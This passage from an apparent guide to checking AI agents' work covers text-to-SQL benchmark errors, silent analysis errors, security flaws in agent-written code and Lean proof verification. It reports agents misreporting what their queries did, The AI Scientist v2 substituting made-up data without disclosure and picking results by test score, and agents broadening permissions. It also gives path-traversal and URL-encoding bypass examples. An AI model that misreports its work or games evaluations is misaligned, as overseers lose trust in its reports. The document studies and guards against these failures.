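However, in a sample of 50 of CSC-32B's queries that differed from the reference, the reference query was wrong in more than half of cases. CSC-32B's query was wrong in 26%, and the question was ambiguous in 10%. On 36 questions, all ten systems passed BIRD's check but differed from the reference under SpotIt, and the reference was wrong on 31 of them.

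SpotIt found databases on which 207 of CSC-32B's 1,094 passing queries returned different results from their reference queries, counting databases first found for other systems' queries. If 26% of those 207 were wrong, then roughly 5% of all the passing queries were wrong. The true share may be higher, because SpotIt only searches small databases and can't analyze every query. On the harder Spider 2.0 benchmark, it could analyze only about half of GPT-5's 57 passing queries, and it found a difference in eight.

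A team without a reference query can have two agents answer the same question separately, then look for a small database on which the two queries return different results (a form of differential testing). The team can easily discuss that database with someone who doesn't read SQL. For the shop, they might ask, "Can one order have two parcels?"

### Errors in BIRD and Spider 2.0

Jin and Zhu audited two sets of questions, BIRD Mini-Dev and Spider 2.0-Snow. BIRD Mini-Dev has 498 different questions. Spider 2.0-Snow has public reference queries for 121 questions and covers much larger databases, with 812 columns on average. An AI agent running OpenAI's o3 first investigated each question by querying the database. Two researchers independently checked every question the agent flagged, and all four members of the team discussed any disagreements. They then looked for the same mistakes elsewhere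 in the same databases. For BIRD, they also included errors that another team had reported.

They found faults in 52.8% of the BIRD questions and 62.8% of the Spider questions. A question can have more than one kind of fault.

| Fault | BIRD | Spider | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query misreads the data | 152 | 44 | A query about schools also includes school districts |
| The query doesn't match the question | 77 | 37 | A date range stops at the start of its last day, so it omits nearly all of that day |
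| The question or the expected output is ambiguous | 78 | 18 | A "doctor's diagnosis" could come from either of two tables |
| The annotator lacked expert knowledge | 28 | 9 | The enrollment figures for grades 1 to 12 include kindergarten |

Like the shop's first query, some of the Spider queries joined tables without removing the duplicates this created. The mistake with school districts is harder to notice. BIRD's documentation called the relevant column "unuseful," and Jin and Zhu discovered its purpose only by looking at the data.

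To measure the effect on scores, they corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions, 48 of which needed changes. For six questions, they changed the database because wrong queries were giving the right result. They then ran 16 systems on both versions. Twelve systems scored higher after the corrections, and the ranking changed a great deal:

| System | Original rank | Rank after correction |
|---|---|---|
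| Contextual-SQL | 1st | 7th |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2nd | 11th |
| GSR | 4th | 13th |
| GenaSQL | 6th | 1st (tied) |
| CHESS | 7th | 1st (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14th | 5th |

CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81% after the corrections. In five cases, it had correctly counted each item once, while the reference query had counted duplicates. The corrected ranking is rough because, with only 100 questions, a score of 81% has a margin of error of about eight points.

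More recent systems score higher on BIRD. The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* gives 80.04% for Gemini-SQL2, about 72.8% for GPT-5.5 and about 70.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. BIRD lists a human score of 92.96%. On a lighter version of Spider 2.0, Interfaze's *Spider-2.0-Lite* puts the company's own model first with 52.9% and Claude Sonnet 5 second with 50.6%. Jin and Zhu did not audit BIRD's hidden test questions or the lighter Spider set, but if those have similar error rates, a gap of two or three points is weak evidence that one system is better.

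### Analyses that go wrong without an error message

A data analysis may involve dozens of queries and calculations, and a mistake in one affects everything that follows. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports leaving out trial accounts although its query included them. A person who read only the agent's explanation would believe that the agent had left them out.

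*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such silent errors are in 580 runs where an agent called DS-STAR scored zero on benchmarks with known answers. In 405 of these runs (70%), the agent delivered a result that looked normal but was wrong. For example, when a task called for two top-five lists side by side, the agent paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other, producing a table of 25 rows instead of five.

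The RADAR system checks each step while the agent works. It rejects a join that has no matching condition unless the agent confirms that it wants every combination. It rejects a filter for "United States" only after listing every value in the column and finding just "USA" and "Canada". If a filter or join leaves no rows, RADAR reports possible causes and lets the agent decide, because an empty result can be correct.

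Across 1,054 tasks, DS-STAR made 405 silent errors and RADAR made 289, or 377 with its checks turned off. Errors in combining or reshaping data fell from 12.4% of delivered results to 3.7%, but errors in choosing which data to use fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A program can detect a malformed join from the tables alone, but detecting that an agent has used the wrong group of customers requires understanding the question.

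Researchers can also expose silent errors by limiting the score that legitimate work can reach. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) did this with two systems that carry out whole research projects. Each system had to train a program to sort sequences of symbols into two classes. The researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so even a program that had learned the true rule would score only 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had trained on the test answers.

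One of the systems, The AI Scientist v2, reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. It had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with made-up data, and its papers did not always disclose this. The researchers found no sign that it had used the test answers. The other system, Agent Laboratory, also used made-up data in one run, but its score of 66% was below the 70% limit, so the researchers had to look at what the system had done to find the problem.

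Test data can also leak into an analysis when an agent uses test scores to choose which result to report. The researchers gave each system five finished experiments and reversed the order of their test scores without changing the training and validation scores. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 never chose the experiment with the worst training and validation scores, but it chose that experiment 49% of the time once it had the best test score. These were 2025 systems, and newer ones may behave differently. The simplest protection is to withhold the test scores until the agent has chosen.

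*SleuthBench* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find patterns planted in public data. A separate program confirmed that each pattern was detectable. The six models, which included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, correctly answered 83.8% of questions about data quality, such as which column marks corrupted rows, but only 41.9% of questions about how one or more variables affect an outcome. Giving the models ready-made summaries and fitted effects raised the second figure to 68.0%. So an agent's claim about what drives sales, for example, needs closer checking than its list of missing values.

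### When the answer depends on the method

Two analyses can disagree even though neither contains a mistake. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading data for one investment fund and asked them to test six hypotheses, including whether trading volume had grown. The middle half of the estimates of volume growth spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variation. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned no more than 0.25 points.

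Reviews by other AI agents barely reduced the disagreement. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it a lot, but mainly because they copied those reports.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets and had an AI auditor read the full record of each. The auditor passed 67%, but on at least one dataset, even those analyses disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative. Agents encouraged to search for support for a hypothesis found it 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told that the hypothesis was implausible. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) also reports that agents given opposing beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data. People requesting an analysis should therefore not hint at the answer they hope for.

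Unclear requests cause a related problem. *Ambig-DS* (2026) isolates it by pairing each clear prediction task with an ambiguous version and scoring both the same way.

When several methods of analysis are reasonable, an agent can try them all. In Gao and Xiao's system, one agent lists the possible choices and another removes invalid ones before anyone has seen a result. A third runs every remaining combination, and a fourth reviews the work. The researchers applied the system to ten published studies, for tens of dollars each, and it reproduced the original estimates in every case. But depending on the study, only 0% to 78% of the valid alternatives supported the main conclusion with a statistically significant result. These percentages depend on which methods the second agent considered valid, so an expert should review its decisions.

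### Checks to run on an analysis

An agent can run most of the checks that a careful analyst runs before trusting a result, but someone who knows the data has to supply some of the information those checks need.

| Check | What a program can do | What a person has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Row counts before and after each join | Count rows, duplicates and unmatched records | Whether one order may have several parcels |
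| Comparison with a known total | Calculate the difference | A comparable figure and an acceptable difference |
| Missing values | Count them in each column | Whether a blank means zero, unknown or not applicable |
| Second derivation | Write another query and compare the results | The intended meaning of the question |
| Planted data | Add records to a copy and rerun the query | How the result should change |

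A join can drop some rows and duplicate others without changing the row count. In the shop example, there are three orders before the join and three rows after it, because order 3 disappears and order 1 appears twice. Counting distinct order numbers reveals the problem, since the three rows contain only two orders.

Comparing totals would also catch this mistake. All three orders together are worth $330, so the shipped ones can't be worth $450. Mistakes with units are often even easier to spot. If one table stores prices in cents and another in dollars, a total may be 100 times too high. But a wrong result can still fall within the expected range, as with Agent Laboratory's made-up data.

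A filter can silently remove rows with missing values. In SQL, the condition `status <> 'canceled'` excludes orders with no recorded status as well as canceled orders. The agent should report how many rows each filter removed, and how many of those had a missing value.

A second derivation should start from the question and use a different method. For example, one query could join the tables while another adds up a list of shipped orders. As with tests, a second agent may share the first one's habits. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compared two coding agents with human research teams on the same question. Plain linear regression appeared in 84% of one agent's models and 60% of the other's, but only 4% of the human teams'.

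The team could plant test data by adding a shipped order worth $1,000 with two parcels to a copy of the database. The total should rise by $1,000, but the total from the shop's first query would rise by $2,000. Adding two $1,000 orders would reveal the error in the `DISTINCT` query, whose total would rise by $1,000 instead of $2,000.

None of these checks guarantees that the agent chose the right data. If it included school districts in a count of schools, the joins could still be correct and a second query could give the same wrong total. The agent should deliver each result with a short, plain-language list of the records it included and left out and the definitions it used, so that someone who knows the schools but not SQL can spot the districts. The list should come from the queries that ran.

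## Checking for security flaws that tests miss

Functional tests check that a program lets its users do what they should be able to do. A security flaw lets an attacker do something they shouldn't, so vulnerable code can pass the whole test suite unless somebody thought of that attack and wrote a test for it.

### A download function that passes its test

Suppose the shop lets customers download their invoices, and an agent writes this function and test:

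```python
from pathlib import Path

FOLDER = Path("/srv/shop/invoices")

def download(name: str) -> bytes:
    return (FOLDER / name).read_bytes()

def test_download():
    assert download("1001.txt") == b"Total: $180"
```

The types agree and the test passes. But in a file path, `..` means the folder above, so a caller who asks for `../settings.env` gets a file that might hold the shop's passwords. The dots aren't even necessary. If `name` is a full path, such as `/etc/passwd`, Python ignores `FOLDER` and opens that file instead. Security researchers call this flaw path traversal, and a short test would catch it:

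```python
import pytest

@pytest.mark.parametrize("name", ["../settings.env", "/etc/passwd"])
def test_stays_in_folder(name):
    with pytest.raises(PermissionError):
        download(name)
```

The test requires one particular error, which matters. If it accepted any error, the faulty function could pass the first case on a test machine that has no `settings.env`, because opening a missing file also raises an error. This version of the function passes both tests:

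```python
def download(name: str) -> bytes:
    path = (FOLDER / name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(FOLDER):
        raise PermissionError(name)
    return path.read_bytes()
```

The function resolves the path and rejects anything outside the folder. But any customer can still read another customer's invoice by requesting `1002.txt`, because the function never receives the caller's identity.

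### How often working code turned out to be insecure

*BaxBench* (2025) measured this gap by giving models 392 tasks, one for each pairing of 28 kinds of web application with 14 programming frameworks. The researchers ran functional tests on each program, then attacked it with expert-written exploits, including path traversal. About half of the programs that passed the functional tests were open to attack.

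Those programs were new, while agents mostly change existing ones. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, therefore built SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks from real Python projects. They made each task from a past security fix:

1. They found a change that fixed a vulnerability and added tests for it.
2. They went back to the version before the fix and removed the whole vulnerable feature.
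3. They had an agent write a request for that feature, without mentioning the flaw.
4. They gave the request to the agent under test, then ran the project's functional tests and the security tests from the fix.

A task qualified only if the original, vulnerable code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, so every task contains a real vulnerability that the functional tests missed. People also checked the security tests and rewrote those that depended on one particular fix.

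SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced the most working solutions, solving 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions both worked and passed the security tests. In one task, it rewrote the function that checks passwords in Django. When an account had no usable password, the agent's code returned an answer immediately, without the slow calculation that normally follows. The answer was correct, but an attacker could time the responses to find out which usernames exist.

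These rates are much worse than a team should expect on ordinary work, because every task involves a feature where a programmer once left a vulnerability. They also don't show that agents write less secure code than people, because the original programmers' code failed the security tests on all 186 tasks.

### Results for 2026 models

Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools, has continued to test newer agents on an extended version of SusVibes. The table combines its leaderboard, *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, with three later reports: Compagna's *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026), and Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

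| Agent and model | Works | Works and passes security tests | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Cursor with GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code with Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
| Claude Code with Fable 5.2 | 64.8% | 36.9% | 57% |

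The share of working solutions that were also secure tripled between Sonnet 4 and Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 also produced many more working solutions. As a result, it wrote working but vulnerable code for 50% of the tasks, compared with 48% for Sonnet 4. A team that merged everything that passed its functional tests would have let in about as many vulnerable solutions with either model.

The 57% for Fable 5.2 is probably not a further improvement. Endor Labs removed 63 of the model's solutions because the model had recalled the published fix from its training data. This also changed the set of working solutions used to calculate the percentage. The model might have solved some of those tasks without recalling the fix, so the corrected scores are probably a little low. The correction lowered Opus 5's secure score from 46.4% to 32.4%.

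A solution counts as "secure" here if it passes the tests for a single known flaw, so it may still contain others. Each agent also tried each task only once. With about 180 scored tasks, a score of 37% has a margin of error of about seven points, so the small differences between the top models could be due to chance.

Figures from security vendors are weaker evidence than figures from independent researchers, because a company that sells protection benefits when agents' code looks unsafe. Endor Labs' leaderboard page, for example, advertises a product for making agents' code secure. Vendors also choose which tasks to count and how to correct the scores, which can change the results substantially. Endor Labs' first report on Claude Opus 4.7 gave it a secure score of 22.9% in Cursor, but the later leaderboard gives 18.4%. To its credit, Endor Labs has said publicly that scoring errors and undetected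 cheating inflated some of its earlier results. The gap between how often agents' code works and how often it is secure is still well supported, because Zhao and colleagues found it independently.

### Whether reminders help

The simplest remedy would be to tell the agent to write secure code. The prompts in Zhao and colleagues' main experiments already included a general reminder to do this, so they tried two stronger reminders with Claude 4 Sonnet.

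| Instruction | Works | Works and passes security tests |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Identify the likely weaknesses first | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Avoid the specific type of weakness, named in the prompt | 55.4% | 15.1% |

Even telling the agent the type of flaw added only about six secure solutions. Asking the agent to identify the risks itself added about five, but reduced the number of working solutions by 13. The agent listed an average of seven types of weakness per task, but often left out the right one. Some solutions that had been secure stopped working, perhaps because the agent concentrated on security and neglected other requirements. Newer models may lose fewer working solutions.

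Vechev (2026) reports in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* that agents wrote vulnerable code more often when the surrounding code was vulnerable. The effect was small for new web applications, where insecure surrounding code reduced the share of solutions that were both correct and secure by 3.4% on average. In C and C++ projects, where the tasks involved memory safety, the average gap between secure and insecure surroundings was 35.4%. Telling agents to be careful weakened the effect but did not remove it.

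When asked to explain their choices, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed other code in the project, yet they recognized the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. It may be worth asking an agent to review its finished change for flaws as a separate step. When a team fixes a vulnerability, it should also search for other instances of the same pattern, since an agent may copy any that remain.

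A scanner gives an agent more specific feedback than a reminder does. But the agent can break working code while responding to that feedback, as happened in Kadam's experiment with a static analyzer, so it should rerun the functional tests after every security repair.

### vinext, a framework rebuilt against existing tests

In February 2026, Cloudflare, which hosts and protects websites, released vinext, a replacement for the web framework Next.js. According to Faulkner's *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, one engineering manager directed the work and spent about $1,100 on Claude. AI wrote almost all of the code and many of the tests, while other tests came directly from Next.js. The team followed the rule "If tests pass, merge." The project had more than 1,700 tests of its code and 380 browser tests, as well as a type checker, a linter and AI reviewers. Faulkner called the result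 experimental and advised caution, although one customer was already using it on a live site.

Security companies soon found serious flaws. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) reports that the company's AI scanner produced 45 findings. A researcher confirmed 24 of them by hand, including four critical ones, though several of the 24 had the same cause.

The worst flaw could give one visitor another visitor's session. vinext kept details of the current request in storage that all requests could share. If Bob's request arrived while Alice's was waiting for data, his details replaced hers, and her page could then load with his account. The tests sent only one request at a time, so they never triggered the flaw.

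Another flaw let visitors skip the login check. Web addresses can represent a character by a code, such as `%61` for "a" and `%25` for the percent sign. vinext decoded each address twice and ran the login check in between:

| Stage | Address |
|---|---|
| The visitor requests | `/%2561dmin` |
| The login check receives | `/%61dmin` |
| The router receives | `/admin` |

The check protected only addresses that start with `/admin`, so it let this one through, and the router then served the private page. Each part worked as its author might expect, but the two interpreted the address differently.

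*How we found and fixed a critical auth bypass* (Sanglé-Ferrière, 2026) describes a third way past the login check. If a developer put the check in a function named `proxy`, it worked during development, but the finished site silently ignored it. Next.js has tests for related mistakes in these files, but nobody had copied them because other tests seemed to cover the feature. A mature project's tests record years of past failures, and copying only the tests for its main features misses many of them.

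Guillermo Rauch (@rauchg), who heads Vercel, the developer of Next.js, also announced seven confirmed vulnerabilities, two of them critical. Vercel competes with Cloudflare, and Hacktron and Sanglé-Ferrière's company both sell code scanning. But these commercial interests matter less than they would for a benchmark score, because other people can reproduce a specific flaw. Hacktron published the requests that trigger several of the flaws and reports that Cloudflare fixed the issues.

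The vinext example shows that a new program can match an old one on thousands of tests and still lack its security fixes. This evidence doesn't show that AI-written frameworks are less secure than human-written ones. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) lists flaws disclosed in May in the original Next.js and the React library beneath it, including ways to bypass login checks and poison shared caches.

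### Scanning the code and its dependencies

Security scanners and dependency checks need little effort, so a team can run them on every change. Many static scanners trace data from places an attacker controls, such as a web request, to places where it could do harm, such as a file path or a database query. If nothing along the way makes the data safe, the scanner reports a possible flaw. It could find the path traversal in the first `download` function, but it might also flag the repaired version if its rules don't recognize the new check as a safeguard. It would probably miss the problem with other customers' invoices, because nothing in the code specifies who owns which invoice.

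Scanners miss a large share of real vulnerabilities. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers for Vulnerability Detection* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) tested six scanners on 27 projects with 192 known vulnerabilities. The scanners missed between 47% and 80% of them. Combining scanners reduced this to between 30% and 69%, but the share of functions flagged rose by 15 percentage points. These results are for C and older tools, so the exact rates won't apply everywhere.

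With miss rates this high, a clean scan is weak evidence that a change is secure. Suppose 10% of changes contain a vulnerability and the scanner misses 60% of those. Even if it never raises a false alarm, about 6% of the changes it passes are still vulnerable.

AI scanners can find flaws that fixed rules miss, such as the disagreement over addresses in vinext, but people have to sort through their reports. Hacktron reported 45 findings, of which 21 were minor or false alarms. Cloudflare has found that AI scanners raise more false alarms on C and C++ code than on code in memory-safe languages such as Rust. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec, some tools run the code to confirm each finding, and others have a second agent try to disprove it.

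A scanner's overall score can hide how many false alarms it raises. Vercel's *DeepsecBench* compares AI models using 231 findings that people have judged. Its score combines precision *P* (the share of reports that are real) and recall *R* (the share of real flaws found), and gives recall more weight:

score = 100 × 5*PR* ÷ (4*P* + *R*)

A scanner that finds 80% of flaws but is wrong in half of its reports scores 71, while one that finds 50% and is wrong in a fifth of its reports scores 54. Vercel gives more weight to missed flaws because they stay in the code, while a false alarm doesn't make code less secure. That makes sense for a one-time audit, but if a scanner runs on every pull request and half of its reports are wrong, people may learn to ignore it.

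A dependency check compares the outside packages a project uses with a database of known vulnerabilities. For example, it should report any version of Next.js 16 older than 16.2.5, which fixed the flaws from May. It rarely flags a version by mistake, though the project may not use the vulnerable part of the package. But it can't find a flaw that nobody has reported, so a clean result for vinext a week after its release would have meant very little. When an agent adds a package, someone should also confirm that it is the intended one and that people still maintain it.

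### Fuzzing and tests for specific threats

Fuzzing runs a program on a large number of unusual or malformed inputs to find ones that make it crash. The tester doesn't have to specify the correct output for each input. Fuzzing works especially well on C and C++ code that reads complicated files or network messages, where a crash often points to a memory error that an attacker could exploit. Extra checks built into the program can stop it at the first invalid memory access, even if that access would not have caused a crash.

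A fuzzer that looks only for crashes would miss the flaw in `download`, because the function returns the secret file without any error. To catch it, somebody has to add a rule that the function must never return a file from outside the folder. The inputs should include known attacks, since random text will rarely contain `../` followed by the name of a real file.

A good rule can reveal a flaw without describing the attack. Compagna describes a SusVibes task about html-sanitizer, a library that removes dangerous code from web pages. The vulnerable version cleaned the text first and then converted unusual characters to ordinary ones. An attacker could write a script using full-width versions of `<` and `>`, which passed through the cleaning and then became working code. A sensible rule is that cleaning the text a second time should change nothing. The vulnerable version breaks this rule because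 the second cleaning removes the script. Fable 5.1 avoided the flaw by converting the characters first.

Other flaws need their own tests, which are easiest to write from a list of what an attacker might want. For the invoice feature, the list could start like this:

| Threat | Test |
|---|---|
| Reading files outside the folder | Ask for `../settings.env`, a full path and an encoded version of each |
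| Reading another customer's invoice | Log in as one customer and ask for the other's file |
| Skipping the login | Send the same request without a session |
| Receiving another visitor's data | Send requests from two customers at the same time, many times over |
| Finding out which invoices exist | Compare the responses for a missing invoice and a forbidden one |

These tests should run on the finished application as well as on individual functions, because the flaws in vinext's login checks came from how its parts interacted or from differences between development and production. An agent can draft the list, but someone who knows the business should add to it. When the team fixes a vulnerability, the test for it should stay in the suite permanently, even if an agent later rewrites the feature.

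### Which changes a person should read

Code that controls logins and permissions needs a human reviewer, because the rules about who may do what are often unwritten. Functional tests also miss excess permissions, because a missing permission breaks something the program needs to do, while an extra one doesn't. An agent that keeps trying until the tests pass therefore has a reason to add permissions but none to remove them.

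Checking for security flaws matters most in infrastructure code, the files that tools such as Terraform use to set up servers, networks and access rights. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, collected 349,156 pull requests that changed such files. Among agents' pull requests that extended existing infrastructure, 24.1% broadened permissions.

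Many of these changes were probably necessary, since a new service often needs access to a database or a storage folder. The study gives no matching figure for extensions by people. Across all kinds of change, 9.8% of people's pull requests broadened permissions, compared with 9.5% of those openly attributed to agents and 14.2% of those containing agents' work under a developer's or bot's name. The researchers could not establish that agents and people differ. An AI model assigned the labels, though people checked a sample. The 24.1% is therefore most useful as an estimate of how many extensions need a closer look.

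A script can find most of these changes by comparing permissions before and after, and CI can then require a person's approval. The reviewer should ask what each new permission is for and whether a narrower one would do. For example, a program that only reads invoices doesn't need permission to delete them.

Reading every passing patch is expensive. Haynes (2026) estimates in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* that reviewing Fable 5.1's 156 working patches would cost about $7,800, at half an hour each and $100 an hour, while generating all its patches cost $672. But 89 of the 156 were vulnerable. Under the earlier rule for skipping review, accepting one of these patches unread would be worthwhile only if a missed flaw did harm equivalent to less than about 53 minutes of work. Ordinary changes are much less likely to be vulnerable, so a team can save its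 reviewers' time for code that handles logins, permissions, payments, secrets or input from strangers.

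## Using machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover every input a program might receive, whereas tests try only some of them. A proof checker is a program that confirms every step of a proof, but this helps only if the proof is of the right statement.

### What people still have to read

A formal proof goes all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that this takes so many steps that a computer generally does the checking. In Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant, the checking is the job of a small program called the kernel. An agent can find a proof by any method, but the kernel accepts it only if each step follows by a fixed rule. (Lean treats a statement as a type and its proof as a value of that type, so the kernel is a very demanding type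 checker.)

Someone needs to read the statement being proved, the definitions it uses and the axioms (the assumptions the proof rests on), but not the proof itself. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference, Lean can't establish that a statement is the one somebody intended.

The following program shows why this matters. It is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and is supposed to sort a list of numbers:

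```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification. It requires that no element of the output `b` is larger than a later one. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list, which has no elements out of order, so it provably meets the specification. What is missing is a requirement that the output contain the same elements as the input:

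```dafny
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset records how often each value occurs and ignores the order. With this line added, the verifier rejects the empty list.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, whose zeros govern the distribution of the prime numbers, has been proved. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof, which was found with Claude, on November 20, 2026. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct.

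The certification followed four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted nine days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The questions were whether the Lean statement means the same as the ordinary mathematical one, whether the code compiles without errors, whether it proves that statement, and whether a bug in the checker could have let a false proof through.

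The statement comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. In ordinary notation, it is that for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. It excludes 1 because a Lean function has to return a value for every input, even where mathematicians leave the function undefined. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) already reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, so nobody wrote it to suit this proof.

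A proof file could still contain a theorem with the right name but a different meaning. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a short file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. A tool called Comparator then compared this statement with the theorem that Alpöge's code proves. According to Reservoir, Lean's package directory, Comparator takes a trusted file with the proof left blank, another file with the full proof, and a list of permitted axioms. An independent tool also confirmed that the two statements were identical. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) confirmed that all 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, which rules out altered definitions.

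The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. One allows a proof to choose an element from any collection that isn't empty, and the other two concern when things count as equal. A reader can also find unfinished work by checking which axioms a theorem depends on. Lean lets an author fill a gap with the word `sorry`, and any theorem that relies on such a gap depends on an extra axiom.

Several programs then checked the steps:

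| Checker | How it differs from the others | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | The official checker | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | Written separately, in Rust | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| lean4lean | Follows the official kernel closely | Accepted all 175,187 files, five of them after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
| con-leche | Comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem | Accepted in just over three minutes on 64 threads |

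Older versions of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, neither accepted nor rejected the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. Sutherland recorded this outcome separately from a rejection, much as SWE-bench separates errors from failed tests.

Lean code can run commands while it compiles, so malicious code could in principle interfere with a check on the same machine. The communities therefore ran the checkers on an exported copy of the proof, which contains only data. The Lean manual treats any unreviewed AI-written proof as potentially malicious and recommends always checking such proofs with Comparator.

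On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version about 76,000 lines long. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that its statements are identical to the original's and that six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run.

None of this explains why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to the argument, but it still takes thirteen steps from the Lean version without proving them. That leaves mathematicians with years of work, but it doesn't matter to a team that only needs to know whether a result is correct.

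### When the statement is harder to check

The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case, because experts had already written and checked the statement. Buzzard gives an example of how a short statement can be wrong: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem and compiles in Lean, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

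Other statements depend on definitions that Mathlib lacks. In November, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what the statement means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had checked all the important definitions.

The Lean code may also prove less than the paper it accompanies. OpenAI's release of AI-generated mathematics in October included Lean code for 290 theorems. Buzzard counted about 38 of these files that don't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed they did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume so.

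### When the checker has a bug

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited two unrelated bugs. The kernel failed to check one part of a definition. Nanoda did check that part, but a different bug made it accept the invalid expression there. Lean's developers produced a fix for the kernel within an hour of learning the cause, and a fix for nanoda's bug already existed.

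In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, a longtime developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, took this as evidence against relying on second checkers. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that the first one missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several. An OpenAI system specialized in cybersecurity had found more bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Because these bugs came from a deliberate search, they show that a second checker can help, but not how often it would catch an accidental error. The Collatz case is a reason to keep every checker up to date.

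Lean's developers responded with checkers that are themselves proved correct. Claude wrote one of these checkers, con-leche, and its proof under close supervision by Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The proof doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-ron, a translation of con-leche into Rust, as protection against compiler bugs, because the same bug is very unlikely to exist in two different compilers.

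The proof also assumes that set theory is consistent, and no checker can remove this kind of assumption. According to *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026), Lean's logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory remains consistent with the addition of infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals," which are very large infinite sizes.

In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to.

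### Proving that software is correct

A proof about a program shows that it meets its formal specification. The specification usually has preconditions, which limit the inputs, and postconditions, which must hold when the program finishes. Dafny programs can be translated into Python, Rust and other languages, while Verus checks programs written in Rust. Both rely on an automatic solver, and the programmer adds hints, such as a fact that stays true each time a loop repeats. Lean proofs usually spell out more of the steps.

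A postcondition for the discount function could require the price to be 90% of the total whenever the total is at least $100. The verifier would then reject the fifth draft, which used `>` instead of `>=`, even if nobody had thought to test an order of exactly $100. But someone who misread the request could make the same mistake in the postcondition.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, measured how often models could write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. They gave nine models thousands of tasks and allowed five attempts at nearly all of them. Most of the tasks took fewer than 100 lines.

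| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
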